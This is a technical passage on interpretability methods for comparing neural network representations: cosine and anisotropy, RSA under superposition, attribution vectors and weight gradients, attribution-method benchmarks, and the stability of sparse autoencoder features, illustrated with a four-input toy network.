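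Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, studied how a dominant coordinate affects similarity scores in 19 models that turn a sentence into a vector. The study compared the scores with human labels on seven datasets. GPT-2 was the worst case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. The best alternative to cosine raised the rank correlation with the labels by an average of 0.055 in the nine models with a dominant coordinate, and by 0.001 in the other ten. The successful alternatives reduce the influence of one huge coordinate by comparing the rank order of the coordinates or adding up absolute differences.

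Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the nine crowded models, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the well-spread models, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse because they carried useful information. This is good evidence that a few directions cause cosine's disadvantage in the crowded models, but also that they should not be removed by default.

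Centring doesn't always matter as much as it does for our four inputs. Holmström and colleagues computed a score based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine include tokens from other languages, and centring changed it by an average of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual neighbours may have changed while the mix of languages stayed the same, but cosines that are all close to 1 can evidently still rank neighbours usefully. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting any geometric score with the average cosine between random pairs and the number of directions that hold most of the variance. Both are quick to compute, and a cosine of 0.95 is hard to interpret without them.

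A low cosine can also be misleading, because two vectors can hold much the same information while pointing in unrelated directions. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared the average of a sentence's token vectors with the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, both taken from the same model. In ELECTRA and DeBERTa, the two vectors were almost at right angles, yet they worked about equally well on a set of language tasks.

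### Easy properties take up more room

Even without rogue dimensions, some of the things a network computes may take up far more of its internal representation than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated properties of a string of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including on strings they had never seen, and used the same kind of linear readout from the same last hidden layer for both answers.

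In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) predicted the layer's activations from each property's value alone and recorded the share of the variance this explained. The easy property explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. The hard property was still at least as important to the network. Shifting the activations along either property's direction changed the network's answer for that property but not for the other, and the hard property needed a smaller shift.

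Ignoring the rest of the layer, suppose each centred activation vector is ±√10 along the easy direction plus ±1 along the hard one, which gives the same ten-to-one ratio. Two inputs that agree only on the easy property have a cosine of (10 − 1)/11, or 0.82, while two that agree only on the hard property have a cosine of −0.82. Any clustering into two groups will therefore separate the inputs by the easy property, and a researcher could reasonably conclude that the network has one concept when it has two.

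The gap arises partly because networks learn easy properties first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed. Networks can also compute a complicated property in several ways, which spread its variance over different patterns. When they trained the hard property first and also counted every pattern over its four bits, the gap disappeared. Properties that were rarer in the training data also accounted for less of the variance.

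The bias can also favour the hard property. Some image classifiers with residual connections devoted more of their internal representation to shape than to colour, although they learned colour first. With dropout, a training method that randomly silences neurons, several common training algorithms produced a slight bias towards the hard property. The direction of the bias depends on the network and the task, so it would be a mistake to correct for "easiness" by formula.

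The same imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, then correlates the two lists of similarities, so it doesn't require matching neurons between networks. When Lampinen and colleagues applied it, a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Two networks that computed hard properties from the same bits could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Their main analysis used Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to variance, but cosine distance gave similar results.

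### The same concepts, packed differently

Superposition can also make networks look different when they hold the same concepts. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived what RSA measures in this case. Let z be the list of concept values for an input, and let a network store it as y = Az. Each column of A is the direction of one concept, and there are more columns than neurons. The similarity of inputs i and j is then

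yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ G zⱼ, where G = AᵀA

G is a table of overlaps. Its entry in row k and column l is the inner product of the directions of concepts k and l. Now take two networks, a and b, that hold the same concepts along different directions. Assume that the concept values have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so that the average of zzᵀ over many inputs is the identity matrix. The average similarity between different inputs is then 0, and the covariance of the two networks' similarities is the average of

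(zᵢᵀ Gₐ zⱼ)(zⱼᵀ G_b zᵢ)

Averaging over j replaces zⱼzⱼᵀ with the identity, and averaging over i leaves Tr(GₐG_b), which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. By the same steps, the variances are Tr(Gₐ²) and Tr(G_b²). The correlation is therefore

RSA ≈ Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²))

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables of overlaps, and it does not depend on the concept values. Liu and colleagues show that linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), another standard score, has the same limit.

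The effect appears with just three concepts and two neurons. In network a, concept 1 has its own axis, and concepts 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. In network b, concept 3 has its own axis, and concepts 1 and 2 point in opposite directions. The two tables have the same three diagonal entries but no nonzero overlaps in common, so the numerator is 3. Each table's squared entries add up to 5, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60, although the two networks hold the same three concepts. Network c stores concepts 1 and 2 on separate axes and doesn't store concept 3. Its score against network a is 2/√10, or 0.63, which is higher than network b's even though network c lacks a concept.

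Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with around a thousand concepts. A pair of networks that shared only some of their concepts could score higher than a pair that shared all of them but was more compressed. When two networks pack the same n concepts into m neurons randomly and independently, their expected score is roughly m/n if m is much smaller than n. Two such networks with 1,000 concepts in 100 neurons would score about 0.09, even though their concepts are identical.

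The formula also covers the easy and hard properties, since its derivation doesn't depend on there being more concepts than neurons. In the simplified version above, the network trained on both properties has a table with 10 and 1 on the diagonal. Its score is 0.995 against a network that holds only the easy property and 0.10 against one that holds only the hard property. So uneven strength and different packing both change the same table.

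Scores that match individual neurons also fall when two networks mix the same concepts into their neurons differently. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) consider a neuron that responds to one concept and whose best match in another network is a neuron that mixes n concepts equally. The two neurons correlate at only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three concepts. To check that training produces such differences, they trained pairs of toy networks from different random weights to store up to 64 concepts in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network that mixed the shared concepts in a similar way.

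### Scores after disentangling

If packing lowers the scores, separating the packed concepts should raise them, and both groups tested this with sparse autoencoders. In the toy networks with 16 and 32 neurons, Longon and colleagues' neuron-matching score rose sharply when they compared dictionary features instead of neurons, and with 32 neurons it came close to 1. With 8 neurons it fell, perhaps because those two networks shared few concepts. Liu and colleagues trained one set of autoencoders with access to the true concept values. With these autoencoders, the similarity score stayed near 1 wherever the concepts were sparse enough to recover, while the score on raw activations fell as compression increased. Autoencoders without that access recovered most of the difference between the two scores.

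The results for real networks are more mixed. Longon and colleagues compared image classifiers trained twice from different random weights. In a vision transformer, disentangling raised the neuron-matching score at both layers they tested. In ResNet50, it raised the score at a late layer and lowered it at an intermediate one, where they suspect that the autoencoder's errors outweighed any benefit. In linear regressions from one network to the other, features predicted neurons better than neurons did, but features usually predicted features less well than neurons predicted neurons. Features also improved predictions of brain activity in people looking at photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer.

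Liu and colleagues compared layers of the image models DINO and CLIP. In most pairs, one network's features predicted the other's activations better than raw activations did. The test was not fully independent of training, because they trained the autoencoders jointly and rewarded each network's features for reconstructing the other's activations, which is close to what the score measured. Using held-out images guards against memorisation but does not remove this overlap. Longon and colleagues also acknowledge that an autoencoder may create new structure instead of uncovering existing structure.

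A weak point of the theory is its assumption that different networks pack their concepts in unrelated ways. Longon and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks, and separate brains, share some preferred axes. Where they do, the scores would fall by less than the formula for random packings predicts. The derivation also treats concepts as uncorrelated, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. Packing seems able to lower these scores a great deal, but how much it lowers them in a typical pair of large models is unknown.

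### The question these scores answer

Liu and colleagues argue that RSA and CKA correctly measure something narrower than whether two networks hold the same concepts. They measure whether the networks arrange the same inputs in the same way in activation space, apart from rotation and overall scale. Both scores weight each direction by its variance and treat overlaps between concepts as part of the arrangement. Testing whether the networks hold the same concepts requires separating the overlapping concepts first.

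Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their networks, with labels that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both properties predicted the labels reliably, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Anyone who builds on a layer in this way needs to know how much of the variation in its activations each property accounts for, and RSA is sensitive to this. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that the networks which looked alike did both compute the easy property. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that two networks share some computation, while a low score is much weaker evidence that their computations differ.

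## Grouping by what drives the output

Sign patterns and cosines describe a layer's activity whether or not the rest of the network uses it. This is how neuron 1 could dominate the cosine between A and C without any connection to the output. The third measure treats two inputs as alike if the same internal parts are responsible for the network's output on both.

### Attribution vectors

An attribution vector lists how much each part of a network contributed to a chosen output for one input. If the parts are the neurons of one layer, the simplest score is each neuron's activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

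contribution of neuron i = aᵢ × ∂f/∂aᵢ

The product estimates how much the output would drop if the activation fell to zero. The estimate is exact when the output depends linearly on the activations, as it does in the small network. There the output is the sum of neurons 2 and 3, so the gradient is (0, 1, 1) for every input.

| Input | Activation vector | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
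| A | (2, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | (0.5, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| C | (4, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | 3 |
| D | (1, 4, 2) | (0, 4, 2) | 6 |

We can compare these vectors by their cosines. A and B have a cosine of 1, because neuron 2 produces the whole output for both. D has a cosine of 0.89 with each of them and 0.80 with C, while C has only 0.45 with A and B. Dividing the inputs into two groups therefore gives {A, B, D} and {C}, which neither sign patterns nor directions produced. Grouping by the largest contributor gives the same result, since neuron 2 contributes most for A, B and D, and neuron 3 contributes most for C. The division isn't very firm, because D is nearly as close to C as it is to A and B. But neuron 1 no longer affects the comparison, which is right if we only care about what produced the output.

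*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) builds an attribution vector for each whole continuation of a prompt. The vector scores entries in sparse dictionaries that imitate the computation of a model's layers, with each score averaged over the continuation's tokens. The paper measures meaning separately, because two continuations can have similar meanings but different attribution vectors, or the reverse.

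### Comparing inputs by their weight gradients

We can also take the gradient of the output with respect to the network's weights and biases, which gives one number for each. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, proposed comparing inputs by these gradients. They had trained a network on badly aligned examples to align maps with satellite images, and its alignments were far better than those in the examples. They argued that errors average out over examples the network treats as similar, so they needed a way to measure that similarity.

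For a plain network, in which each weight acts only once per input, the measure has a simple form. The weight from unit i to neuron j multiplies the activation aᵢ, so the gradient with respect to that weight is aᵢδⱼ. Here δⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to neuron j's pre-activation. The list of these values for a layer is its backward signal, so called because the algorithm computes it by working back from the output. For a second input, with activations a′ and backward signal δ′, the inner product of the two gradients over one fully connected layer is

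Σᵢⱼ (aᵢδⱼ)(a′ᵢδ′ⱼ) = (Σᵢ aᵢa′ᵢ)(Σⱼ δⱼδ′ⱼ)

Adding up the layers gives

similarity = sum over layers of (a · a′)(δ · δ′)

In each layer, the vector a contains the values the layer receives, plus a constant 1 for the bias. Two inputs are therefore similar if the layers receive similar activations and changes in each layer would affect the output in similar ways. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients turns the result into a cosine.

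In the small network, the hidden layer's backward signal is (0, 1, 0) for A and B and (0, 1, 1) for C and D. The output has no bias, and its backward signal is 1 for every input.

| Pair | Hidden layer | Output layer | Total | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 5 | 0.53 |
| C, D | 9 × 2 | 12 × 1 | 30 | 0.53 |
| A, C and B, D | 9.5 × 1 | 8.5 × 1 | 18 | 0.77 |
| A, D and B, C | 5 × 1 | 4 × 1 | 9 | 0.39 |

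The cosines in the last column use each input's total with itself, which is 9.5 for A and B and 57 for C and D. The cosine for A and C is 18/√(9.5 × 57), or 0.77.

Weight gradients therefore give the groups {A, C} and {B, D}, whereas activation times gradient gives {A, B, D} and {C}. Both methods use gradients of the same output in the same network, but B and D are the only pair that both methods group together.

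Part of the disagreement comes from neuron 1. Its connection to the output has a weight of zero, but training could raise that weight, and the output would then change in proportion to neuron 1's activation. This weight accounts for 8 of the 18 points for A and C. If we delete the connection, the cosine for A and C falls to 0.67, though the groups stay the same. Most of the rest comes from the hidden layer's term, which includes the similarity of the inputs.

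Activation times gradient identifies what produced the current output, while weight gradients show how much a training step on one input would change the output for another. This carry-over can differ by direction. A small training step on A that raises its output by 0.01 raises the output for C by about 0.019, but a step on C that raises its output by 0.01 raises the output for A by only about 0.003. The cosine of 0.77 is the geometric mean of these two carry-over ratios.

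Charpiat and colleagues proved that, in a plain network with a linear last layer, two inputs with a cosine of 1 have the same output and the same value for every activation that can affect it. Inputs whose attribution vectors have a cosine of 1 can still have different outputs, as A and B do with outputs of 0.5 and 2.

The result is weaker for convolutional networks and transformers because they use the same weights at many positions. The gradient is then a sum over positions, and a layer's term becomes the sum of (aₚ · a′_q)(δₚ · δ′_q) over every position p in one input and every position q in the other. Charpiat and colleagues point out that in convolutional networks, a high score then implies only that the first layer's activations have similar averages over positions, weighted by each position's effect on the output, not that the activations themselves are similar. Influence functions,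 which trace an output back to training examples, also compare weight gradients, but they depend on the training loss and its second derivatives.

### Quanta discovery from gradients

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used weight gradients to look for a language model's skills. They conjecture that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that larger models learn more of them, starting with those that are useful most often. If two predictions rely on the same quantum, their gradients should be large for the same weights. The method, quanta discovery from gradients, has four steps.

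1. Collect tokens that the model predicts correctly and with confidence. Michaud and colleagues used 10,000 tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means the model gave the right token a probability above 90%.
2. For each token, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute the cosine c for every pair of gradients and convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π.
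4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as a graph with links weighted by similarity and divides it where the links are weak.

The method needs a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million weights apart from its embeddings. When they set the number of clusters to 400, many but not all of the clusters showed a coherent behaviour. In most, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognisable reason. Some clusters were more abstract, such as one containing continuations of numerical sequences, where the correct number differed each time.

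The method itself probably favours clusters with a single answer. At the model's output, the backward signal of the loss is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability. Two examples with the same correct token therefore start with similar backward signals, even if different computations led to the predictions. The conversion in step 3 also narrows the differences between pairs. Gradients at right angles get a similarity of 0.5, and the small network's three cosines of 0.77, 0.53 and 0.39 become 0.78, 0.68 and 0.63.

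The method puts each token in one cluster, which assumes that each prediction relies on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic", and their data are evidence against it. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which under their theory means that several quanta contributed. Clusters of sign patterns have the same problem.

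They also checked whether cluster sizes fit their theory. If quanta vary in how often they are useful as the theory requires, cluster size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support at best, because a toy version of the clustering process produced similar curves when the data had many dimensions and a lot of noise.

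### Clustering by activations, effects or gradients

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to the same small model, Pythia-70M, and tried several kinds of data as input to the clustering.

| Data for each context | Two contexts are alike if |
|---|---|
| Activations | the activity inside the model is similar |
| Activations of sparse autoencoder features | the same features are on |
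| Estimated effects of activations | the same activations drive the prediction |
| Estimated effects of features | the same features drive the prediction |
| Weight gradients | similar changes to the weights would improve the prediction |

The estimated effects are activation-times-gradient scores for the log-probability of the correct token. Contexts differ in length, so Marks and colleagues either used a fixed number of positions at the end or summed the values over all positions. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a pair of tokens from earlier in the text, because it consistently predicts these well.

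Marks and colleagues ran five variants on one model and one body of text, but the variants differed in more than their similarity measure. For weight gradients, they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection and applied k-means clustering to 100,000 contexts. For the other four, they applied spectral clustering to 8,192 contexts. Any difference between the resulting groups could therefore come from the algorithm or the sample rather than the similarity measure. Marks and colleagues discuss example clusters and describe evaluating clusters as an open problem, so it remains unclear how far the variants would agree.

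Their examples show that a cluster can mix mechanisms. In one cluster, the model always predicts "to" before a verb. They traced the features that caused this prediction and found two separate routes. One responds to words that an infinitive can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other responds to the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". Another cluster contains numerical sequences, where the model combines a general ability to count upwards with several pattern detectors, each tied to a particular number. It is therefore better to treat a cluster of similar attributions as a hypothesis that its members share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses clusters this way when searching for circuits.

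### Choosing an output and a baseline

An attribution vector explains one output, and choosing a different output can change the groups. Suppose the small network had a second output that added neurons 1 and 3. The contributions to it would be (2, 0, 0) for A, (0.5, 0, 0) for B, (4, 0, 2) for C and (1, 0, 2) for D. D would now be the odd one out. If we explain the first output minus the second, neuron 3 cancels, because it adds equally to both. C's contributions are then exactly twice A's, and D's are exactly twice B's, so the groups are {A, C} and {B, D}, a third grouping of the same activation vectors.

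A language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, so researchers usually have to choose which output to explain. Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers commonly explain either a token's raw score, called its logit, or its probability. Explaining the difference between two tokens' scores is often more informative. For example, to study grammatical number, Marks and colleagues explained the difference between the log-probabilities of "is" and "are", which cancels out anything that raises both equally.

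Activation times gradient also contains a hidden comparison with zero. The general form is

contribution of neuron i = (aᵢ − baselineᵢ) × ∂f/∂aᵢ

The baseline can be zero, an average activation, or the activation for a contrasting input. Marks and colleagues paired "The teacher" with "The teachers", so a part gets credit only if it responds to the difference between them. When an input had no natural counterpart, they used zero.

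Changing the baseline from zero to the average of the four activation vectors changes the cosine between A and D in the small network from 0.89 to −0.98. Neurons 2 and 3 are both below average for A and above average for D, so each neuron's contribution now has opposite signs for A and D. Both results are valid, because the zero baseline is used to explain why there is an output at all, and the average baseline to explain why it is higher or lower than usual.

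A baseline can also put a network into a state that never arises in normal use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and training covered the altered states they create. A method that replaces activations with a baseline that training didn't cover is therefore not faithful, even if its scores correctly predict what happens.

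### Choosing the parts

The parts can be as large as a whole block of a transformer or as small as one component of a weight matrix. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared parts of two sizes across five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice questions. The larger parts were attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons. The smaller parts were individual neurons within the MLP blocks. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores.

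With the larger parts, a median of 88.6% of those selected for a prompt were also selected for at least half of the prompts for the same task. This consistency is weak evidence that the parts are specific to the task, because many of the same parts were also selected for other tasks. Removing a task's own set of parts reduced performance by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. The sets of neurons were much more specific to each task, but the median share reused across a task's prompts fell to 3.9%. This suggests that grouping prompts by large parts will make unrelated prompts look alike, while grouping them by single neurons will make prompts for the same task look different.

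Researchers also attribute outputs to edges, the connections through which one part affects another. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studied how an earlier number biases a later estimate, found that scoring edges identified more faithful circuits than scoring parts. This result makes sense because a part can matter through only one of its connections.

The parts can even be pieces of the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the weight matrices of a small language model into about 10,000 active components. They then looked for a small set that could reproduce a single prediction, in which the model closes an angle bracket. When they switched off the components that seemed unimportant, a set of 14 was enough. When they instead removed the other components, wholly or partly, in whatever combination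 did the most damage, the set of 14 failed completely and they needed 158.

The milder test missed components that matter. Removing one group of attention components from the intact model lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same group from the set of 158 hardly affected the prediction under the milder test, but lowered the probability to 0.021 under the stricter one. So even after we choose the parts, which ones we find responsible for the output depends on what we allow the remaining parts to do.

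### One gradient or several

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a part, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing it, usually a large change. If a part has already pushed a probability close to 1, changing it slightly has almost no effect, even if removing it would make the probability much lower. Integrated gradients reduce this problem, called saturation, by averaging the gradient at several points on the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, then multiplying the average by the difference between the actual and baseline values.

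The difference shows up in the small network if we attribute the output for C to its two inputs, 4 and 1, with (0, 0) as the baseline. The gradient at C is (1, 2), so using that gradient alone gives contributions of 4 and 2, which add up to 6, twice the actual output. Neuron 3 causes the error because it is on at C but off for the first 60% of the path from the baseline. The gradient is (0, 1) for that 60% and (1, 2) for the remaining 40%, so its average is (0.4, 1.4). Multiplying the inputs by this average gives contributions of 1.6 and 1.4, which add up to the correct output of 3.

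Real models show the same kind of error. Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient estimated the effects of most features well but underestimated them in the earliest layers, where averaging the gradient over ten points improved the estimates considerably. In the study of anchoring, integrated gradients gave more faithful circuits than a single gradient in seven of eight edge-level comparisons.

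### How much the methods disagree

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares many attribution methods on a public benchmark with 12 combinations of task and model. Each method ranks a model's attention heads and MLP blocks. The test keeps the highest-ranked components, which form a circuit, and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting input. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The faithfulness score averages this measurement over circuits of different sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25, and scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A second score, compactness, measures only how often the right answer still scores higher than the alternative, and gives more weight to small circuits.

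| Method | Faithfulness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Replacing one part at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

On five of the 12 combinations, the single gradient's faithfulness score was within 0.01 of the random score. RelP and AttnLRP both change the rules for computing gradients to distribute credit more evenly. They differ mainly in how they treat attention, and this difference nearly doubles the faithfulness score. Replacing one part at a time measures each part's effect directly, but it does worse than integrated gradients. A likely reason is that parts can compensate for one another, as the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel do.

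Arora and colleagues' own method learns a ranking by training it to preserve the model's behaviour with different numbers of parts intact. This is close to what the benchmark measures, so a high faithfulness score is partly expected. On compactness, the method barely beats integrated gradients. It also learns one ranking for a whole dataset, so in this form it can't supply an attribution vector for each input, and grouping inputs still requires one of the other methods.

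Arora and colleagues found that the stronger methods produced similar rankings, and that the weak gradient methods differed from them much more over MLP blocks than over attention heads. This suggests that some of the disagreement between methods is error, which better methods can reduce.

Li and Subramani found a more worrying mismatch between integrated gradients and RelP. On the same prompt, the two methods' scores for heads and blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They also used the Jaccard index to compare the sets of parts selected for a task. This index divides the number of parts the sets share by the number that appear in either set. The two methods' sets for the same task had an index of 0.23, while the sets that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the selection more than changing the task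 did. RelP's low score on the benchmark suggests that it may be responsible for much of the difference, although the benchmark used mostly different models for much the same kinds of task.

Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' responses, ranks the parts of a model by their direct contribution to the final score and by the effect of replacing them. In a reward model called Skywork, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.256. On one example, the last few MLP blocks contributed most directly, but replacing them had almost no effect, while replacing parts of the first two layers had the largest effects. Early layers act through later ones, so a measure that counts only direct contributions misses most of what they do. The exact correlation means little because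 the test used only one pair of responses for each quality it examined.

These comparisons concern which parts a method selects. The effect on groups of inputs could be smaller, because a method that misses the same block for every input may still group the inputs correctly. It could also be larger if the errors vary from one input to the next. Computing the groups again with a second attribution method would test this directly.

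## Grouping by sparse dictionary features

The fourth measure rewrites each activation vector in terms of entries, or features, from a learned dictionary and compares inputs by the features they use. The variants that Marks and colleagues clustered already relied on such features. Whether those groups are meaningful depends on where the features come from.

### How training produces a dictionary

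A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts both halves to lower

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

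The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use less of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note that the directions need a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

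The penalty also distorts the strengths. If x is c times one feature's direction, the loss is (c − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = c − λ/2. So every strength comes out too small, and a feature doesn't fire when c is below λ/2. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each input. Neither design's loss measures whether a feature makes sense to a person or how the rest of the network uses the activations.

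### Two kinds of group

The simplest group consists of all inputs that activate one feature. An input usually activates several features, so the groups overlap, and each input isn't limited to one label as it is in clustering.

To get separate groups, we can compare two inputs' whole sets of active features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features active for both inputs divided by the number active for at least one. Li and Subramani used this index on sets of network parts.

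*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reduces each document's feature strengths to on or off and applies spectral clustering to the table of Jaccard scores. It filters the features beforehand so that the clusters reflect the aspect of the documents a researcher cares about. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) keeps more detail by comparing texts token by token. For each token in one text, it finds the token in the other text that shares the most active features, then averages the shared-feature counts. If every token has exactly k active features, counting shared features ranks pairs of tokens just as the Jaccard index does, because s shared features give an index of s/(2k − s).

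### Two dictionaries for four inputs

Suppose an SAE for the small network has three features with directions (4, 1, 0), (1, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1). (Their lengths differ to keep the numbers simple.) A is half of the first direction, and C is the first direction plus twice the third. B and D are the same as A and C, but with the second direction in place of the first. The encoder can find these strengths exactly. For feature 1, it computes ReLU((4a₁ − a₂)/15), where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. This gives 0.5 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B and D. Subtracting a₂ cancels the overlap with feature 2, so a feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ.

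We could also use the three neurons as the dictionary, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Then a feature is on exactly when its neuron is on, and the codes are the sign patterns.

| Input | Features on, learned directions | Features on, neurons as dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 2 |
| B | 2 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Total active entries | 6 | 10 |

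In the first dictionary, feature 1 fires on A and C and feature 2 fires on B and D, which gives the direction groups. Feature 3 fires on C and D but not on A and B, which gives the sign-pattern groups. The overlapping groups therefore include both earlier answers, but clustering can keep only one of them. The Jaccard index is 1/2 for A and C and for B and D, 1/3 for C and D, and 0 for the other pairs, so the two clusters are {A, C} and {B, D}. With the neurons as the dictionary, the index is 1 for A and B and for C and D, and 2/3 for the other pairs, so the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}.

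Both dictionaries reconstruct all four vectors perfectly, so we can only use sparsity to choose between them. The first uses 6 active entries and the second uses 10. With directions of length 1, the strengths add up to 16.4 for the first and 19 for the second, so the penalty in the loss is also lower for the first. Choosing the first for these reasons reflects a preference for short descriptions, because the network would compute the same outputs whichever dictionary we chose. Grouping inputs this way therefore involves choosing a dictionary, even if we just accept a default size and penalty.

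### Changing the random seed

The features an SAE learns depend on the network, the data and the seed, a number that determines the SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with different seeds on the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single run misses interpretable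 features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This looks better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

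The design of the SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE | Features on per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The design with the most repeatable features also gives the least accurate reconstruction. More training improves repeatability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

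The unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for their firing less often, and still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

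Taken together, the unstable features of one run occupy much the same part of activation space as those of another, so they are not just noise. An experiment with artificial data suggests why the individual features differ between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built vectors from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe a plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns.

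Two SAEs can also agree on directions and still group inputs differently, because the encoder determines which features are active on each input. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU SAE on artificial data with about 3,000 known directions. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.983, but the feature strengths correlated with the true strengths at only 0.833. Solving for the best strengths separately for each input, with the same dictionary, raised the correlation to 0.975. Choi and colleagues then trained dictionaries this way from the start, without an encoder. On activations from vision and language models, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for strengths than the average of six SAE designs. This method requires solving an optimisation problem for every input, which an encoder avoids.

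### Changing the size of the dictionary

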